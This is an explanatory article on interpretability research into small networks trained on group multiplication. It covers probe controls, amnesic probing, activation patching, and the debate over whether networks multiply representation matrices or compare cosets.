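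Kvinge and colleagues tested the alternating subgroup of S₅ (60 of the 120 elements), the subgroups of rotations in D₃₀ and D₅₀, and the subgroups of C₁₀₀ with 50 and 20 elements. Probes generally did substantially better on subgroups than on random subsets, especially in later layers. They plot this difference during training for transformers on S₅ and perceptrons on D₃₀.

The results varied widely between networks. Some networks predicted products accurately even though the subgroup probe did little better than guessing. Results for the three transformers trained on S₅ for the plot varied so much that Kvinge and colleagues left out their confidence intervals, which they had drawn for the perceptrons. They also noticed that probes couldn't detect the alternating subgroup in transformers that converged on S₅ within 20–50 epochs, but could in those that needed more than 100. They suggest that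 the cleaner solutions associated with grokking may capture more algebraic structure.

The extra training itself could also matter. A network that converges after 30 epochs might develop the same structure if training continued to epoch 150. Probing fast and slow learners after the same number of epochs would help distinguish these explanations.

### A lookup table would pass the control

The random subset controls for information about the operands but not about the answer. Suppose H contains half of the group, as it does in all but one of the cases above. Both operands are then in H for a quarter of all questions, so a probe that always predicts "no" is right 75% of the time.

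Now suppose that researchers balance the data so that half of the questions have both operands in H. The other half is split equally among questions with only the first operand in H, only the second, and neither. The answer lies in H when both operands do and when neither does. For example, two even numbers have an even sum, and so do two odd numbers. A probe that can read only whether the answer lies in H will therefore be wrong about the questions with neither operand in H, which make up a sixth of the data, and right about the rest, for an accuracy of 83.3%.

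More generally, if H contains 1/m of the elements, this probe scores 1 − 1/(2(m + 1)) on balanced data:

| Size of H | Questions with both operands in H | Always predicting "no", all questions | Reading only whether the answer is in H, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| half of the group | 25% | 75% | 83.3% |
| a fifth of the group | 4% | 96% | 91.7% |

Without balancing, information about the answer wouldn't help. If the subgroup H contains half of the elements, only half of the questions with an answer in H have both operands in H, so the best possible accuracy with this information is still 75%.

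A random subset offers no such shortcut. For a random set of 50 elements in C₁₀₀, each answer comes from a similar mix of questions. On balanced data, even a probe that could read the exact answer would average only about 54% accuracy.

A lookup table that stores all the products and gives its answers as one-hot vectors would therefore pass the test. A linear probe could add up the output units for even answers and score 83.3% on the subgroup of even numbers in C₁₀₀, but only about 54% on a random subset. The difference of 29 percentage points would count as evidence for a concept of a subgroup, although the table contains no such concept.

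The later layers of an accurate network resemble this table because they have to distinguish the possible answers. Kvinge and colleagues found the clearest advantage for subgroups in these same layers. The advantage could show that the networks represent which operands belong to the subgroup, but it could also come partly or entirely from how they represent the answers.

### Comparing questions with the same answer

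Researchers can remove this shortcut by comparing questions that have the same answer. In C₁₀₀, 100 questions have the answer 8. Both operands are even in 50 of them, as in 2 + 6, and odd in the other 50, as in 3 + 5. A probe that can read only the answer would score exactly 50% on these questions.

The same design works for every subgroup. If g⋆h and g are both in H, then h must be in H too. So whenever the answer is in H, either both operands are or neither is. For the subgroup of C₁₀₀ with 20 elements, each answer in H comes from 20 questions with both operands in H and 80 with neither. Using all 20 questions of the first kind and a random 20 of the second would balance the data for each answer.

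The random-subset control should likewise compare questions with both operands in R to questions with neither, balanced for each answer. If the network merely retains the identities of the operands, the probe should do equally well on H and R. Clearly better performance on H would be evidence that the activations group the operands by subgroup.

### What a probe can memorise

The random subset resembles a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced for language in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to read the part of speech of each word from ELMo, a language model. High accuracy could mean that ELMo represents parts of speech, or that the probe recognises individual words and has memorised their labels. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising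 them. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise far more. Two layers of a network can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise.

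*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to a control task that gives each word a fixed random label. Such a task may be fairly trivial and unlike natural language, and the best way to solve it is pure memorisation. The objection matters for groups too. Testing a probe on a random subset shows how well it can memorise the subset's members, but not whether the subgroup's labels are easier to read because they are related to something else, such as the answer.

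Splitting the probe's data by element would prevent memorisation altogether. If researchers divide the questions at random, nearly every operand in the probe's test questions also occurs in its training questions. They could instead reserve some elements, train the probe only on questions without them and test it on questions that contain only reserved elements. The network would still have trained on every element. For a random subset, the probe would average about 50% on balanced data, because one element's membership implies nothing about another's. For a subgroup, it could do better if the network represents the members similarly. Here too, the questions should be balanced for each answer.

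### How much of the activations the property explains

Even an accurate linear probe may use only a very small part of the variance in the activations. One-hot encodings of the elements of C₁₀₀ are an extreme example. A linear probe can separate the even numbers from the odd ones perfectly, but this division explains only 1/99 of the variance in the encodings. Any other division into two equal halves explains as much, so by this measure the subgroup of even numbers is no different from any other set of 50 elements.

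Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that this problem is quite general. They prove that, under certain conditions, a linear probe can read a property from random features to any desired accuracy, given enough of them. In a simulation, they passed the two coordinates of a point through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained network. With about 100 hidden units, a linear probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly.

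They therefore propose reversing the probe: predicting the activations from the property and measuring how much of their variance it explains. With 1,024 hidden units, the ordinary probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from every network. But the coordinates explained about 20% of the variance in the activations of untrained networks, 78% in networks trained to recover the coordinates, and 99% when that training also used weight decay.

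In a group network, one could compare how much of the variance subgroup membership explains with how much membership in random subsets explains, again using questions with the same answer. But a low share wouldn't rule out that the network uses the subgroup. As Kutluozen and colleagues point out, their measures are linear, so a property that the network encodes faithfully along a curve would also score poorly.

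### When a probe finds nothing

Linear probes have the same limitation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present and whether it can be read linearly. It describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

*PermuFormer* tested whether probes could read two properties of a permutation from its network's activations. One was the permutation's length, which is the number of pairs of objects in the wrong order. The other was whether the permutation is even, meaning that it belongs to the alternating subgroup. A permutation is even exactly when its length is an even number. However, the probes could read length as soon as the network had processed the question, and evenness only once the network was writing out intermediate steps. If a network arranges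 permutations along a line by length, even and odd ones alternate, so a single cut-off can't separate them.

A network can distinguish every element of a group without making its subgroups linearly readable. Suppose it places the six permutations of three objects at the corners of a regular hexagon, alternating between even and odd. A linear classifier with six outputs can identify every corner, but no straight line separates the even corners from the odd ones, and the best line classifies only four of the six correctly. The lookup table passed the subgroup test because it has a separate output unit for each answer. A network that represents its answers in fewer dimensions could fail the test while answering just as accurately.

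Such differences occur in practice. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to compose sequences of 100 permutations from S₃ or S₅ and give the product so far after each one. In some trained models, a linear probe could read from early layers whether the final product was even. In others, it could do so only from the last layer or not at all. In all the models, though, a probe for the product itself became more accurate from layer to layer. Models could differ in this way even when their training runs differed only in the order of the data.

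For S₃, Li, Guo and Andreas found that models with early information about evenness arranged the six products like the corners of a triangular prism. The three even permutations were at one end and the three odd ones at the other, so a plane could separate them.

The models without this early information tended to converge faster, as Kvinge and colleagues' transformers did when the alternating subgroup was undetectable. But the models without the early information also tended to generalise better to longer sequences. This counts against the idea that better solutions generally make more algebraic structure detectable with probes, although composing 100 permutations is a different task from composing two.

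More flexible probes can find structure that linear ones miss, but they are harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a complex probe may compute the property itself from other information in the activations. It recommends using the simplest probe that works, comparing it with probes on random representations, and repeating the analysis with different random starts. Repeating the analysis is especially important here because the results vary so much between networks.

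### From presence to use

Even a probe that passes all these controls may be reading information that is left over from an earlier layer and that the network no longer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore recommends treating a probe's result as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the activations.

One such test is amnesic probing, which removes the information that the probe reads. For a probe with weights w, it replaces the activations v with

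v′ = v − (v·w / |w|²) w

Then w·v′ is zero for every question, so this probe can no longer distinguish between them. If the network uses the direction w to track whether numbers in C₁₀₀ are even or odd, its answers should get worse, perhaps by being even when they should be odd.

A drop in accuracy does not prove that the network uses the property, because removing the property's direction may also damage other information. Removing the direction that a probe found for a random subset would show how much damage to expect. If accuracy doesn't drop, the network may still use the property, because it may have a second copy of the information or another way to reach the answer.

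Activation patching replaces activations instead of removing them. Researchers run the network on two questions, such as 2 + 6 and 3 + 6. They then run it on 3 + 6 again, replacing the activations at a chosen place with those from the 2 + 6 run. If the answer moves from 9 towards 8, the substituted activations contain information that the network uses.

Li, Guo and Andreas measure how far the answer moves with a normalised score. In this example, let D be the logarithm of the probability of 8 minus the logarithm of the probability of 9. The score is

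(D after patching − D for 3 + 6) / (D for 2 + 6 − D for 3 + 6)

The score is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the preference for 8. If D is 6 for 2 + 6, −4 for 3 + 6 and 1 after patching, the score is 5/10, or 0.5.

Replacing all the activations in a late layer would change the answer in any accurate network, but it wouldn't show that the network uses the subgroup of even numbers. A more specific test changes only the part of the activations along the probe's direction. If v comes from 3 + 6 and u from 2 + 6, the patched activations are

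v + ((u − v)·w / |w|²) w

If the network uses this direction to represent whether the first operand is even, patching along it should change the answer from 9 to an even number, though not necessarily to 8. Patching along the direction for a random subset should not tend to produce even answers. In the permutation models of Li, Guo and Andreas, patching supported the probing results, because models from which a probe could read evenness early also used it in their predictions.

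A successful patch is evidence that the activations influence the answer, but it doesn't fully explain how the network calculates that answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that an intervention can affect several features at once, or produce the expected answer through a route the network doesn't normally use.

### Similarity and circuits in language models

The similarity test for commutativity comes from research on language models. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues (2025) suggested that a model with a concept of commutativity might represent a⋆b and b⋆a more similarly. They also looked for properties of the individual numbers and for geometric structure in the activations.

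Kvinge, Coda and colleagues found that the models stored a lot of information, including which numbers divided a and b in the expression a × b. Divisibility is related to subgroups because the multiples of any fixed number form a subgroup of the integers under addition. They could also reconstruct a patch of the plane from some models' activations. However, these structures tended to be local and fragile. A probe that works on one range of numbers may therefore fail on another, so researchers should test probes on numbers outside their training range.

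*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* examines which connections between components the model gemma-2-2b uses for addition, not how similar its activations are. It divides sums into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each type, it estimates the importance of about 79,000 connections. A connection's importance is the average change in performance when it is disrupted by patching in activations from another sum of the same type. The study then ranks the connections by importance for each type and calculates the correlation between the rankings for different types.

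*Circuit Stability* concludes that gemma-2-2b doesn't respect commutativity. Sums with a longer first number, such as an eight-digit number plus a two-digit number, fell into a separate group from sums with a longer second number at a correlation threshold of 0.6. If the model treated both orders alike, one might expect them to depend on the same connections. The model also tended to be more accurate when the first number was longer, and accuracy on the two orders sometimes differed by more than 20%.

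The difference in accuracy supports this conclusion as a claim about the model's answers. If a model is right 80% of the time in one order and 60% in the other, it must be right in exactly one order for at least 20% of the pairs. The difference in connections is harder to interpret. A model has to align the digits of the two numbers before adding them, and their positions in the text change when the longer number comes second. It could therefore use different connections for the same method. *Circuit Stability* acknowledges that its measure doesn't detect such similarities between algorithms.

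The grouping also depends on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 types of sum belong to one group, which suggests that they share some important components. As the threshold rises, the groups split until every type is separate. Judging the difference between the two orders would require knowing how well the rankings agree for two random samples of the same type of sum.

The method also can't detect an effect of order when both numbers have the same length, because swapping them produces another sum of the same type. Swapping the numbers in 40,000 + 7 changes both their order and the position of the longer number, whereas swapping them in 48,213 + 10,562 changes only their order. A more direct test of commutativity would therefore use numbers of equal length and measure the important connections separately for sums with the larger number first and sums with the smaller number first.

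## What reverse-engineered networks compute, and what that predicts for the tests

Probes and patching usually test for one property at a time, but for small networks trained on group products, researchers have worked out, or reverse-engineered, most of the computation between input and answer. We can use that computation to derive the expected results of tests for the identity, commutativity and subgroups.

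### Addition as rotation

One can add 3 and 5 modulo 10 by turning a clock hand through 3/10 of a circle, then through another 5/10, and reading its position. Networks trained on modular addition do something similar with several hands that turn at different speeds. For addition modulo n, a hand of frequency k represents the number a as the angle 2πka/n.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, summarise how Nanda and colleagues found this method in a network for addition modulo 113. The input weights turn each operand into the cosines and sines of its angles. The hidden units combine these into the cosines and sines for a + b. The output layer then gives each possible answer c the score

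Σ A_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), summed over the frequencies k that the network uses

where A_k is a positive number that sets the strength of frequency k. The network chooses the answer with the highest score. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c = a + b, so all the frequencies support the correct answer, but they support different wrong ones. For 3 + 5 modulo 10, with frequencies 1 and 3 at strength 1, the scores are:

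| Possible answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **2.00** |
| 7 or 9 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| 6 or 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 1 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 4 or 2 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer would score only 0.19 higher than 7 and 9. Adding the second frequency raises its margin over the best wrong answer to 1.5.

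Computing cos(x + y) requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Each hidden unit only adds its inputs, so the products come from its nonlinear response to the sum. For example, if a unit squares cos x + cos y, the result contains 2 cos x cos y, which equals cos(x + y) + cos(x − y). The result also contains unwanted terms, but these can cancel across units with different phases.

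The formula is an idealisation. In a forum post of June 2026, Brook Stefanou examined a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The sum of the operands accounted for about 98% of the variance in the network's scores, but the formula, with the three frequencies the network mainly used, explained only about 55%. Most of the rest came from multiples of those frequencies. Different circuits can also produce similar scores. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) recounts that researchers have described two circuits for modular addition, the "Clock" and the "Pizza".

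### From rotations to matrices

Other groups need more than rotations of a clock hand. A representation ρ assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(g⋆h). A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones, and every finite group has a finite list of irreducible representations.

The group of permutations of three objects has three irreducible representations. One assigns 1 to every permutation, so it can't distinguish between them. The sign representation assigns 1 to e, r and l and −1 to the swaps a, b and c. The third treats the permutations as movements of an equilateral triangle, so it assigns 2×2 rotation matrices to e, r and l and reflection matrices to the swaps.

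Chughtai and colleagues propose that networks score each possible answer c by

Σ A_ρ tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)), summed over the representations ρ that the network uses

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and a representation's character is the list of its traces. Because ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹) = ρ(a⋆b⋆c⁻¹), the product is the identity matrix when c is correct. One can choose the matrices so that every row has length 1, which means no diagonal entry can exceed 1 and only the identity matrix has 1 in every diagonal position. The trace of such a d×d matrix is therefore at most d, and only the identity matrix has trace d.

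For a⋆b = l, using the triangle and the sign at strength 1, the scores are:

| Possible answer | Triangle | Sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **l** | 2 | 1 | **3** |
| e or r | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| a, b or c | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The sign alone would leave l, e and r tied. For b⋆a, the same totals occur, but r has the total of 3. In a cyclic group, ρ(a) is a rotation by 2πka/n and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), so the cosine formula is a special case.

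### Why the identity needs no special rule

The trace formula depends only on a⋆b⋆c⁻¹. As c runs through the group, so does a⋆b⋆c⁻¹, so every question produces the same scores in a different order. The correct answer always has the same score and the same margin over the other answers, so e⋆g is no easier than any other question. The network represents e by the identity matrix and multiplies by it as by any other, so its answers obey the identity law without a separate rule. This may explain why Kvinge and colleagues saw no jump in identity accuracy.

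An even simpler explanation for their perceptrons doesn't depend on the trace formula. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* describes a symmetry of the task. Replacing every first operand a with g⋆a and every second operand b with b⋆h changes the answer a⋆b to g⋆(a⋆b)⋆h. A perceptron has separate weights for first operands, second operands and answers, so this change only renames its units. Random starting weights and a random selection of training products are equally likely before and after the renaming. Some choice of g and h turns any question into any other, so every held-out question has the same expected accuracy at every stage of training.

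Accuracy on the identity or on a subgroup therefore can't systematically exceed overall accuracy in a perceptron. In a single run, a perceptron might learn one row of the table early, but that row would be no more likely to be the identity's than any other element's. The accuracy curves for perceptrons would have looked roughly the same whatever the networks had learned.

Transformers allow fewer renamings because they use the same vector for an element in both operand positions, so both positions must be renamed in the same way. In a cyclic group, adding g to both operands and 2g to the answer still works if the output has its own weights, so 0 can be renamed to any other element. In a symmetric group on at least three objects, no such renaming moves the identity. Transformers trained on S₄, S₅ and S₆ could therefore have learned the identity's row and column early, so the absence of a jump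 there, which the trace formula predicts, is real evidence.

### Commutativity and subgroups

Over the complex numbers, each irreducible representation of a finite abelian group assigns a single number to every element. This is because the matrices in any representation of the group commute, so they can all be made diagonal together. For addition modulo n, the k-th representation assigns the number cos(2πka/n) + i sin(2πka/n) to a, and a network stores the cosine and sine separately. Multiplication of numbers is commutative, so a network that multiplies these numbers doesn't have to learn commutativity separately.

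The cosine formula doesn't explain why symmetric consistency rose faster than equal-value consistency in the transformers of Kvinge and colleagues. It depends only on a + b, so it gives 3 + 5, 5 + 3 and 1 + 7 identical scores. A less idealised formula does distinguish them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* derives the scores of a very wide network with squaring units and the same input weights for both operands. For abelian groups with an odd number of elements, each answer's score is, up to a scale factor and a constant,

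- 2 if the answer is a⋆b, plus
- 1 if it is a⋆a, plus
- 1 if it is b⋆b.

Modulo 15, both 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 give 2 points to 8 and 1 point each to 6 and 10. 1 + 7 also gives 2 points to 8, but its other points go to 2 and 14. If some disturbance made such a network answer wrongly, it would tend to make the same mistake when the two numbers are swapped and different mistakes on other questions with the same answer. Kvinge and colleagues suggested that this pattern might indicate a concept of commutativity, but here it comes from the network's design, which adds shared vectors. Their transformers are more complicated, so this is only a possible explanation.

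The same formula gives doubles a larger margin than usual but gives the identity no advantage. For 7 + 7, all 4 points go to 14, so the margin is 4. For 0 + 8, the correct answer 8 gets 2 points while 0 and 1 get 1 each, so the margin is the ordinary 1. Tracking accuracy or loss on doubles would therefore test this theory better than tracking the identity.

Some representations can't distinguish all the elements of a group, and the elements they map to the same value form a coset of a subgroup. Modulo 10, frequency 2 gives 8 and 3 the same score, because they belong to the same coset of {0, 5}. Frequency 5 distinguishes only even numbers from odd ones. In S₅, the sign representation shows only whether a permutation belongs to the alternating subgroup.

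The representations a network uses vary from run to run. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 perceptrons on S₅. Most learned two representations, typically the sign and the "standard" representation, which uses 4×4 matrices, but some learned others. Transformers tended to learn fewer representations. The standard representation is enough on its own to solve the task, and the sign is uncorrelated with every entry of its matrices, so a network that used only the standard representation could answer perfectly while giving a linear probe little information about the sign. This might be why probes found the alternating subgroup in some of Kvinge and colleagues' transformers but not in others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still discover only after training which representations a network has learned.

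### Multiplying matrices or comparing cosets

Researchers disagree about how the networks arrive at these scores. Chughtai and colleagues argue that the networks multiply representation matrices. Their main example is a perceptron with 128 hidden units trained on S₅. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores, and discarding the rest reduced the test loss by 70%. The input weights used only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, one for the sign representation and 16 for the entries of the standard representation's 4×4 matrices.

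In the hidden units that handled the standard representation, only 11.3% of the variance matched the matrix of the product, ρ(a⋆b). Removing this part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) had no effect. Chughtai and colleagues found the same general pattern in seven groups, with both perceptrons and transformers. These results are strong evidence that the networks use information about ρ(a⋆b), but weaker evidence that they obtain it by multiplying two matrices.

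In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They argue that the network works with cosets. Suppose a hidden unit checks whether g⋆h moves object 1 to place 5. For that to happen, g must move object 1 to some place p, and h must then move whatever is in p to place 5. The unit can assign the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible places. It takes the number for the place where g puts object 1 and subtracts the number for the place from which h moves an object to place 5. The result is zero exactly when the two places match.

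The permutations that move object 1 to a given place form a coset of a subgroup with 24 elements, so the unit's output depends only on which cosets its two operands belong to. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs as well as for zero, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed to detect every mismatch. Together, the checks for all 25 combinations of object and place identify the product.

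Stander and colleagues measured how closely each unit followed this pattern by summing the variances of its input within the cosets of a subgroup and dividing by the total variance. A result of zero means the input depends only on the coset. Across 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, more than 99.2% of units scored below 1 for some subgroup, and the vast majority of those scored below 0.000001. Removing the remaining units left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

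Stander and colleagues also changed the networks in ways that should have predictable effects. Reversing the sign of one operand's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which is zero only when the two contributions cancel, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. A coset circuit should benefit from this change, and they note that the matrix multiplication explanation doesn't predict the improvement.

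The match with traces can't settle the dispute, because counting cosets produces the same scores. For S₅, the trace of a standard matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The trace for a⋆b⋆c⁻¹ is therefore the number of objects that a⋆b and c move to the same place, minus 1. The correct answer matches a⋆b on all five objects and scores 4, while a wrong answer matches on at most three and scores at most 2.

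Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, showed how both descriptions can fit the same weights. Take five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The standard matrices of S₅ rearrange these vectors just as the permutations rearrange five objects. Wu and colleagues found units whose response to the first operand x has the form

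b · ρ(x)a

where b is one of the five vectors and a is a fixed vector. This is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It also takes at most five values, one for each place to which x can move b, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed.

A complete circuit needs one unit for each pair of vectors, with one vector for the first operand and one for the second, which makes 25 units. This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another of the same size, formed by multiplying each standard matrix by the sign of its permutation. The other representation needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 units.

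Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to guarantee a network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Its scores depend only on x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, where x and y are the operands and z is the possible answer. The correct answer therefore outscores the others by the same margin on all 14,400 questions, so checking one is enough. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Whenever the margin exceeds this difference, the real network must answer correctly.

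This method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅. It took 0.75 seconds on average, while checking every question took 2.20 seconds. A similar method based only on cosets couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. That doesn't refute the coset explanation, because the calculation may have been too pessimistic about the worst case. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks without a useful guarantee didn't fully fit their own explanation. For example, some were missing pairs of vectors. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

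Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results were in the same direction. Passing those interventions is therefore limited support for any one mechanism. But all the networks Wu and colleagues examined used weighted sums of matrix entries and were constant on cosets, so neither earlier group was wrong about the weights. In later work on dihedral groups, *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, Wei, Wiltzer and colleagues report that exact and approximate coset circuits also play a key role in perceptrons.

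The result of a subgroup test depends on which cosets the network uses. Kvinge and colleagues probed for the alternating subgroup of S₅, but the circuit described above relies on the 24-element subgroups that each leave one object in place. A network could use subgroups for nearly everything it does and still fail a probe for the alternating one. Probing for the 24-element subgroups would be a fairer test.

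### Why training finds these solutions

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* explains why individual units specialise in a network with one hidden layer of squaring units, trained on the complete table and starting with small outputs. Using an approximation of the loss that holds early in training, it proves that almost every random start leads each unit to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The unit's weights for an element g then have the form v · ρ(g)u, or its real part, where ρ is that representation and u and v are fixed vectors. Wu and colleagues' units have this form too, but the theorem doesn't show that the vectors come from a small set, the property that produces the cosets.

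A proof also shows that a sufficiently wide network answers every question correctly for abelian groups with an odd number of elements. The evidence for perfect accuracy on non-abelian groups comes from experiments.

Which representation a unit learns depends largely on chance. In an abelian group, if the angles are already aligned, the unit learns the representation that is strongest at the start. Representations with larger matrices tend to start with a larger share of the weights because they have more entries, and networks trained on S₄ did learn them more often. This fits the S₅ perceptron of Chughtai and colleagues, in which 119 units used the standard representation and 7 used the sign. But none of their 50 perceptrons learned the largest representation of S₅, which has 6×6 matrices, so starting strength can't be the only influence. The theory also doesn't cover grokking, because it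 describes training on the complete table, with no held-out products.

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (November 2026) studies the delay experimentally. Before training, it calculates which part of the input-weight space a perceptron needs for S₅. For the standard representation, this part has 16 of the 120 dimensions. Ordinary networks reached 95% test accuracy after a median of 64,050 steps. With the input weights confined to those 16 dimensions, the median fell to 150 steps. Networks confined to a random subspace of the same size couldn't fit the training data.

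The study also did the reverse, leaving networks only representations that map some non-identity elements to the identity matrix. If K is the set of elements that all these representations map to it, no network can exceed an accuracy of 1/|K| over the whole table. With only the sign available, |K| is 60, so the limit is about 144 of the 8,640 test questions on average. The exact limit for the split used was 149, and all ten networks got 149 right.

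In ordinary runs, the sign representation was dominant for much of the delay. At step 10,000, it accounted for 96% of the part of the scores that followed the group's structure, while test accuracy was still near chance. These networks had learned to distinguish even from odd permutations tens of thousands of steps before they could multiply them. As with even and odd sums, subgroup accuracy would not have revealed this.

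Moving the input weights towards the 16 dimensions at step 5,000 shortened the delay by a factor of 2.2, which supports the claim that finding those dimensions takes up much of the delay. The result doesn't favour matrix multiplication over cosets, however, because moving the weights towards a full set of coset functions, which contains the 16 dimensions, shortened the delay just as much.

### Two groups with the same traces

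In *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, Stefanou tried to separate the two explanations by training the same transformer on two groups whose irreducible representations have identical traces. The groups were the dihedral group D₅₂ and a dicyclic group, each with 104 elements. D₅₂ has 53 two-element subgroups, while the dicyclic group has only one. Some of the dicyclic group's 2×2 representations require complex numbers, whereas all of D₅₂'s can be written with real ones. If a network treats the groups differently, something other than the traces must be responsible.

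In the first write-up, the only clear difference was how hard the groups were to learn. The network generalised in 35 of 38 runs on the dihedral group, after about 20,000 epochs on average. On the dicyclic group, it generalised in 29 of 38 runs and took about twice as long. Neither explanation predicts this difference, because both describe the finished network, not how it trains.

In the larger write-up of June 2026, Stefanou raised the number of runs to 138 per group and changed one of the conclusions. Stefanou measured how much of the variance in the scores the full matrices explained beyond their traces. The groups had not differed clearly across 27 pairs of successful runs (p = 0.25), but across 105 pairs the average was 6.3% for the dihedral group and 3.8% for the dicyclic group (p = 0.0019). This difference was the opposite of what Stefanou had predicted, and it was no longer significant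 without the ten dihedral runs with the largest values. The finished networks therefore seem to differ between the groups, but not in a way that clearly supports the idea that they multiply matrices.

Both write-ups also report that cosets explain nothing beyond what the representations explain. Linear probes could often identify the product's coset perfectly, but the representations that the network used were enough to account for the probes' success. This is expected if Wu and colleagues are right, since the units they describe follow both cosets and representations.

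The probes also covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets are the same. The circuits that Stander and colleagues found mostly use subgroups that are not normal, such as the permutations that leave a particular object in place. A test of the coset explanation would have to include the corresponding candidates in the dihedral group, which are the subgroups made of the identity and one reflection.

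## A transformer that recognises the identity when symbols change meaning

Networks whose symbols have fixed meanings can treat the identity like any other element. For *In-Context Algebra*, Eric Todd and three colleagues trained transformers on letters whose meanings change between sequences. These networks have a separate method for handling the identity, and all three kinds of evidence support this.

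### Letters without fixed meanings

Each training sequence lists 200 products, or facts, and the network learns to predict the next symbol. A very short sequence might look like this:

dm = b, kb = b, dd = m, mb = d, kd =

Here k, d, m and b stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 under addition modulo 4, but the sequence doesn't include this mapping. The answer still follows from the fact that kb = b. Only the identity of a group leaves any element unchanged, so k must be the identity and kd = d. The letters change meaning between sequences, so in the next one k might stand for a reflection of a pentagon.

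To make a sequence, Todd and colleagues choose one or more groups at random from C₃ to C₁₀ and D₃ to D₅, then give each element its own letter from a set of 16. If there are several groups, their facts appear in mixed order, so the network also has to work out which letters belong to the same group. The network cannot memorise the tables in advance, because there are about 29 billion ways to assign 16 letters to the elements of a ten-element group, and a training run of 75,000 steps contains only 9.6 million sequences.

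The main network has a width of 1,024 and four layers, each with eight attention heads.

### Five rules and a test set for each

Copying goes a long way on this task. After 200 facts, a network can answer about 90% of questions by copying an earlier fact, compared with about 45% after 50 facts. High overall accuracy therefore says little about algebra. Todd and colleagues built five test sets, each for a different rule that is enough to find the answer. The four facts above happen to illustrate all five:

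| Rule | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | dm | b, because the same fact appears earlier |
| Commutative copying | md | b, copied from dm = b |
| Identity | kd | d, because kb = b shows that k is the identity |
| Cancellation | db | k, because d already gives m and b with other letters on its right, and b already gives b and d with other letters on its left |
| Associativity | bb | m, because b = dm, so bb = d(mb) = dd = m |

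Cancellation works because a group's table, like any Latin square, has no repeats in a row or column. The test set for commutative copying leaves out sequences that contain the question. The test sets for the last three rules also leave out sequences that contain the question in reverse.

The table shows accuracy on 400 sequences per set:

| Rule | 5 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
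| Copying | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | 92% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity | 94% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Cancellation | 57% | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Associativity | 65% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 40% |

Even if a rule is enough to answer the questions in a test set, the network may have used another method. In a long sequence, cancellation can often answer an identity question too. Short sequences are more informative because cancellation can seldom rule out every wrong answer with only five facts, yet the network answered 94% of the identity questions in these sequences correctly.

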